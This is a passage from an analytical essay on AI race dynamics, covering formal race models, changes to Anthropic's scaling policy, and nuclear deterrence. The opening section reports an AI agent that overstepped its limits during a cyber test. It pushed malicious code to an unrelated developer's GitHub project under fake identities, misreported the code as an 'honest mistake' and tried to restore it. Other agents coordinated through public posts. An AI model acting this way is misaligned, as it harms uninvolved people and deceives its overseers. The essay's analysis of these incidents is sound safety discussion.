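In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with such actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then guessed that its target downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there run by a developer unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the developer to approve it. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the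 problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the code back. The developer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

This fits the claim that a capable system will look for means its makers did not intend. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. But UK AISI's account contains no sign that the model sought power for its own sake, and no agent tried to break out of its secure environment. The testers had also made some of the tasks harder by mistake, so that going beyond the permitted scope appeared to be the only way to succeed. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke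 the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

Mythos 5 might have thought that the developer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. If a model can produce a bad excuse for doing what helps it finish a task, its ability to recognise harm is not enough to stop it from causing harm.

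Incidents this serious seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for other cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found four, all in tests where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, and no others of similar or worse severity. It relied partly on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, so it could have missed something. Rarity would also be less reassuring with a superintelligence, because a single failure might be enough for every side to lose.

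### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

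METR reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

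Their review was fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions during the company's review. Their reason for agreeing with the rating matters more here than the rating itself. If today's models are safe mostly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

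### Which steps the critics reject

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI that improves AI will quickly lead to superintelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

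If the first doubling of AI capability takes a year and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 per cent more time instead, ten doublings take about 26 years. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which shows that AI can now accelerate AI research, but not whether successive doublings are getting shorter or longer.

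If Thorstad is right that progress will be slower, the risk is lower, because people would have more time to notice and correct misalignment. Alignment would still be necessary, because a superintelligence that took decades to arrive could have the wrong goals. Slower progress would also weaken the case for racing, since a lead of a few months would be worth much less.

Other critics accept that AI may become extremely intelligent but doubt that intelligence would quickly give it the power to defeat any army. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon, whose objections Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle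 to overcome.

Factories, weapons and supply chains probably do take time to build, and a misaligned system without robots would probably need human help for a while. But adoption is slow partly because people are cautious, and a system that had escaped control would not wait for permission. It might also hide its aims while people gave it more responsibility, in which case slow adoption would delay the catastrophe without preventing it.

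A third group expects current alignment methods, or improved versions of them, to keep working. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, copy it, and test it as often as they like, which is more control than anyone has over a person or an animal. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. They challenge the argument most directly because they deny that training leaves an AI's goals dangerously uncertain. But a risk as low as 1 per cent would not automatically justify racing. If the rival were 20 per cent likely to build a superintelligence and its project were equally risky, racing would be better only for someone who thought extinction less than about 25 times as bad as domination.

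There is some evidence for this optimism. Newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and UK AISI compared them. But XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised the test.

Developers can still learn a great deal from failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm, as they did in July. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that those lessons might not carry over to a superintelligence, but they have not shown that the lessons cannot. The weaker version of the argument is easier to defend than theirs because it requires only a substantial chance that alignment fails, which neither METR's reviewers nor Anthropic's own head of alignment science can rule out.

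### Losing control without dying

If humans permanently lost control but most of them survived, the side that won the race would still lose what it raced for, because the AI would rule its territory as well as its rival's. This would be about as bad as extinction for a government that cares only about its own independence, but much less bad for people who care mainly about human lives. Those people would therefore have less reason to accept a rival's domination to avoid this outcome than to avoid extinction.

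How much weaker depends on how the AI treats people. Some philosophers think that a superintelligence might come to hold the values we would hold if we were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that intelligence may not lead to moral insight, and that even an AI that recognised the right values might not act on them. But if those philosophers were right, life under an AI could be better than life under a brutal human government, and someone who feared tyranny might prefer to risk losing control.

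If engineers contained a powerful system after it had damaged their own country's networks, that country would suffer most and its rival might take the lead. The claim that every side loses therefore holds only if the system is too capable for anyone to contain and its goals leave little room for human interests. Both governments might slow down in response to a smaller accident, but the one that escaped the damage might instead speed up.

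## How competition lowers safety

The danger of a superintelligence depends partly on how carefully its builders work. Careful work takes time, and a company or country that expects a rival to finish first has less time for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off, and several later models of AI races build on it.

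### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. If the disaster would kill everyone, the winner's safety level is the probability that everyone survives.

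A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is 1/k, where k is how many times worse extinction is than domination, so a k of 10 gives an enmity of 0.1. The model leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe someone who preferred extinction to a rival's victory, as Russell said Hook did.

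In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so the extra chance adds 0.008 to its expected payoff. But its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own level. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5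 if both had chosen full safety.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(e·n), or full safety if that number is above 1.

When teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up does not want to overtake it. If the gap between their capabilities is Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s, where e is enmity. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. If the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the highest safety level the leader can keep is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep a level of 0.4.

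If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. If the result is above 1, the team chooses full safety. The least capable teams therefore take the most risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the average risk is 67 per cent.

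The table shows the average risk of disaster for other cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with a µ of 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (k = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 (k = 2) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 (k = 10) | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 (k = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
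| 5 | 0.5 (k = 2) | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 (k = 10) | 0% | 40% | 22% |

The risk of disaster falls when there is less enmity between teams, and usually rises when there are more teams. But even two teams that each think a disaster ten times as bad as losing run a 39 per cent risk of one if they know only their own capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When nobody knows how capable any team is, the risk is never higher than when each team knows its own capability or every team's, because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.

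The risk also depends on µ, which measures how much capability matters for winning compared with skipping precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, raising µ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 67 to 23 per cent. When µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to win. For example, with a µ of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about half a per cent. The model can show what makes a race more or less dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ for AI.

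### Adding luck

In this model the best score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore gives the weaker of two states some chance of winning. The paper calls a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state skips adds more to its chance of winning.

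The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and America greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same pattern, competitors will take more risks as they get closer to superintelligence, which is when a mistake would do the most harm.

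Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race can be safer when rivals know about each other's progress. Two states that learn how capable they both are may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut corners to win. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

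False beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while America had 40. This example suggests that a state may hurry because it wrongly thinks it is losing, but it is little evidence of how careful the missile engineers were.

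So far only the winner's precautions have affected the risk of disaster. If the loser's tests can also cause the disaster, each state bears the full disadvantage of its caution but gets only part of the benefit. If the two states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when cutting corners gains so little that both would choose full safety anyway. This version probably fits AI better, because a dangerous system could escape from a company in second place.

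*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental support for the models' conclusion that the competitor who is behind has the strongest reason to take risks. However, an idealised experiment cannot measure how large the effect is inside a real company.

### When companies can respond to each other

The teams in these models choose a safety level once, while real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. Better AI raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. The firms care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only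 as lost income.

Each firm can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Suppose racing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's, so each gains 10 points if both race. Suppose also that the annual risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 10 per cent, the firms cannot sustain pacing, and they race. If it is above 20 per cent, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is not stable. Between 10 and 20 per cent, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

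A firm that slows down alone in this middle range earns less than it would by racing, though sometimes only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5 per cent less. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because racing then brings less extra growth.

In this model, firms would slow down if they knew a technology was extremely dangerous. A moderate risk is more worrying, because at 9 per cent a year both firms in the example would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 59 per cent. A firm that underestimated the risk might race even if the true figure was well above 20 per cent. But executives who cared about human lives as well as profits would slow down sooner.

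Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could race for months before its rival noticed. If the safe pace is half of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months, a cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if rivals would notice cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies.

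This differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because the two models describe different situations. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot respond if a rival cuts corners, so learning that the rival is close only tempts it to cut corners too. A firm that can respond needs to see what its rival is doing, or it has no reason to trust the rival's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, considers firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot monitor each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

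### What companies in a hurry give up

These models reduce safety to a single number. In practice, competition could affect it in several ways.

The most obvious way competition lowers safety is by reducing the time available for testing. A company may shorten its tests, but even tests of the usual length can take too long if new models arrive quickly. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to test whether its models increased the risk of biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and the company said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outside reviews are also slow. METR published its reviews of the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models in October and November. Both delays happened while companies were competing, but laboratory work and careful reviews would take months even without competition.

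Competition also gives companies good reason to hide their methods and unreleased models, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether those models are safe. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment are one example.

Staff and computing power that go to safety cannot also go to building better models. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to align superintelligence and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. Competition could explain this, but so could internal disagreements or a change of research plans.

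Companies in a race are also likely to use AI to build its successors, because human researchers are slower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, considers AI systems that could manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence about whether those systems are safe. It adds that AI might eventually do much of the research on which risk assessments rely, in which case people should treat much of the key evidence as suspect. Checking that evidence independently would take time, so a company that skipped the checks would move faster. This could be the most serious effect of competition, because a hidden problem in one model could pass to the next.

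People who favour racing reply that faster progress also helps safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need advanced AI to study and can also use it to help with the research. This is a good reason to want capable models, but a race also leaves researchers less time to study each one before the next arrives.

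### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest public example of competition changing a company's safety policy. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter measures are only recommendations.

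Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

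Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, likewise says that Anthropic could always have revised its key commitments if other developers did not make similar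 ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt costly safeguards or stop.

We can be fairly confident that competition helped to end a public promise, because Anthropic said so and its new policy makes several commitments depend on what competitors do. The evidence does not show that competition made the company's existing models less safe. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund reasonably infer that the change makes a dangerous release more likely in the future, but this is still a prediction.

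Other changes are harder to attribute to competition. In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards and also changed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers covered by the standard did not call for such protection, though one could suspect that the company relaxed a rule it was struggling to meet in time.

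Competition has also improved safety in some ways. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can at similar cost. Companies are much less likely to compete on safety in this way when it means stopping development for months than when it takes little time or money or helps their reputation.

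### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to build a long lead and then slow down near the end. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains a version of this plan for a company and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

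The models partly support this plan. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, the capability gap divided by the enmity, so a bigger gap allows more caution. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and if µ is 1, a quarter of two-team races have a gap at least that wide. With an enmity of 1, full safety requires a gap of 1, which occurs only if the leader has the highest possible capability and its rival has none.

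A long lead can also make the other side more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise describe a case where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races on. The leader's caution then gives little protection, because the laggard's AI could also cause the disaster.

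A leader in the race might not know that it was safe to slow down, because it would need to know how far behind its rivals were, counting what they had built but not released. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions for its promise apply. By the time America found out that it was not behind the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles, it had ten times as many. A government that made the same mistake about AI would keep racing when it could have stopped.

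A leading developer would also need to know when its own systems were becoming too dangerous. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its 2026 policy sets the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that progress inside the company is already about that fast, yet it could call it only plausible that the July models had crossed even an early warning threshold. If the warning signs are this unclear, a leader might use up much of its lead deciding whether it needs to slow down.

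Even a leader that recognised the danger might not stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if safety research is close behind. But if safety research is too far behind, which is when a pause is most needed, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to its existing AI for too long. The model describes profit-seeking firms, so it is an imperfect guide to governments, which might care more about survival. However, a government that had spent years telling its citizens that it must win would also find it hard to announce a pause.

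Anthropic's promise would end as soon as the company no longer believed it had a significant lead, even if it had not solved the safety problem. A six-month lead allows at most six months of waiting if the rival keeps going at full speed. Theft could shorten the wait further, because a rival state that stole the leader's best model during a pause could catch up at once without having done any of the safety work. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that it is "currently not possible" to protect AI models from the most capable state hackers.

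## How a lead in AI could become domination

The case for winning the race depends on what a country would lose by coming second. People who think losing is the main danger believe that a country that came second could no longer defend itself and might never regain the ability to do so.

### From automated research to permanent rule

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, all much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons soon after.

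The Gulf War of 1991 is the main example of how decisive such a lead can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them.

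Once robots can do most physical work, they can build more robots and factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's economy might then grow by tens of per cent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Nuclear weapons would normally protect a weaker country from such an army, so the argument depends on the leading country being able to defeat them. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Tiny drones might cross the border and sabotage the weapons before launch. If some missiles survived, the leading country might have thousands of interceptors for each one. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance. If AI improved fast enough, a few months might be enough. Before any factory had time to expand, the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's forces by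 hacking or threaten its leaders with a small swarm of drones.

The loss might be permanent. A robotic army could obey one person completely, with no soldiers to refuse orders or join a coup, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detectors. Aschenbrenner rests his case only partly on Western values being better. He also says he does not know what the right values are and therefore wants societies to be able to compete, experiment and correct their mistakes, which is a reason to fear permanent rule by anyone, including one's own side.

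### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares this fear. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI by developing it quickly, securing its own supplies and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy.

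The advantage might be temporary at first, but Amodei hopes democracies could make it last. The best result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left democracies without a serious rival. He admits that this would be very difficult and would take extraordinary wisdom to balance threats against rewards.

He later put numbers on the military argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, including 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He thinks an enemy three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He still wanted to protect the American lead in September, when he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

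In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Amodei does not propose conquest, and members of the coalition would keep control of their own affairs. But a country outside it would be dominated if it had to accept terms from a power it could not resist, even if the terms were generous. Some people in China already fear something similar. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Irene Zhang quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who worries about what society would become if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

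### What a decisive advantage requires

Three things have to happen before a lead becomes a decisive advantage:

1. The leader's AI pulls so far ahead that a lead of months or a few years makes a great difference to military power.
2. Rivals cannot copy or steal the AI before the leader has used it.
3. The leader turns its better AI into a way of defeating a nuclear-armed state, including its submarines, its mobile missiles and any retaliation that survives the first attack.

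If each of these had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, a lead would become a decisive advantage only one time in eight.

There are several possible routes to the third condition, and a leader could combine them.

| Route | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | Better sensors find every nuclear weapon, and drones or missiles destroy them all at once | A few surviving weapons could still destroy cities |
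| Missile defence | Cheap interceptors stop whatever the enemy launches | The enemy can use decoys or deliver bombs without missiles |
| Cyberattack | AI disables the networks and satellites that armies need | The enemy can isolate its most important systems and repair others |
| Manipulation | Propaganda, blackmail and surveillance give the leader control without an open attack | Nobody knows whether AI could persuade or frighten enough people |
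| Production | Robot factories build far more weapons than the enemy can | Large conventional forces do not remove a nuclear threat |

### Can one country stay far enough ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader would have to get many levels ahead, which would give its rivals time to respond.

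The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a few months creates. Suppose a decisive advantage requires a gap of 15 levels, and the leader is six months ahead. If AI advances by one level a month, the gap is six levels. If AI research speeds up to three levels a month, the gap is 18 levels, which is enough. This is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei emphasize AI that improves AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that the leader could use each generation of AI to design the next and become very hard to catch. He accepts that countries could defend themselves against drones and hacking, but thinks they would need comparably powerful AI to do it.

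Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement makes it more likely that the leader loses control of its AI. If that happened, no country would have a decisive advantage. They also point out that developers may get less and less improvement from more computing power and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A rival can catch up partly by training its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. They regard the size of future leads as an open question, because better algorithms might not have the same diminishing returns.

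Theft is a simpler way to catch up. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where the top level means a company can keep out the most capable state hackers. Aschenbrenner, who favours racing, agrees that China could easily steal American secrets. Some people object that the thieves would lack the practical experience needed to use the secrets. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already know how to train large models, and that someone could explain the most important algorithms in an hour-long phone call.

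Theft therefore makes it harder for the leader to gain a decisive advantage, but the leader could still lose. Aschenbrenner fears that a rival could steal an AI that does research, take fewer precautions than the AI's owner, and reach superintelligence first. The rival would also need enough computers to run it, and those are much harder to steal.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in AI research but has about nine times as much computing power. Parrack calls the research lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it by theft or distillation. But even with equally good models, America could run about nine times as many copies as China. A leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might also do research about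 1.9 times as fast. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers cannot divide every task among more machines.

If Parrack is right, the United States is much better placed than China to gain a decisive advantage. American officials who fear that China will gain one have to explain how it would overcome both its shortage of computers and America's lead in research. Aschenbrenner tried to do this in 2024, arguing that China could make usable AI chips, although they cost two to three times as much for the same performance, and that in the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as America's entire capacity. China could plausibly catch up this way over time, but the argument is less convincing if superintelligence arrives within a few years, because Amodei, who is also worried about China, thinks China is several years behind in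 producing advanced chips in quantity.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to give a state a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade, and it has kept them despite America's much larger arsenal.

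Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Better drones or a bigger economy would not change this. To change it, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop almost all of them afterwards.

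A calculation shows how hard the first would be. Suppose a country keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and two survive on average. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one hack might disable many weapons and one planning mistake might spare many. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions, so he does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

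The country under threat could also make the attack harder. It could build decoys, disconnect its weapons' control computers from outside networks and move its forces at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, America, Russia and China could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into enemy cities in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

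These measures could preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might go off by accident or end up with people its owner never meant to have it. Fearon accepts that states might take risky steps to restore their ability to retaliate. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might attack first.

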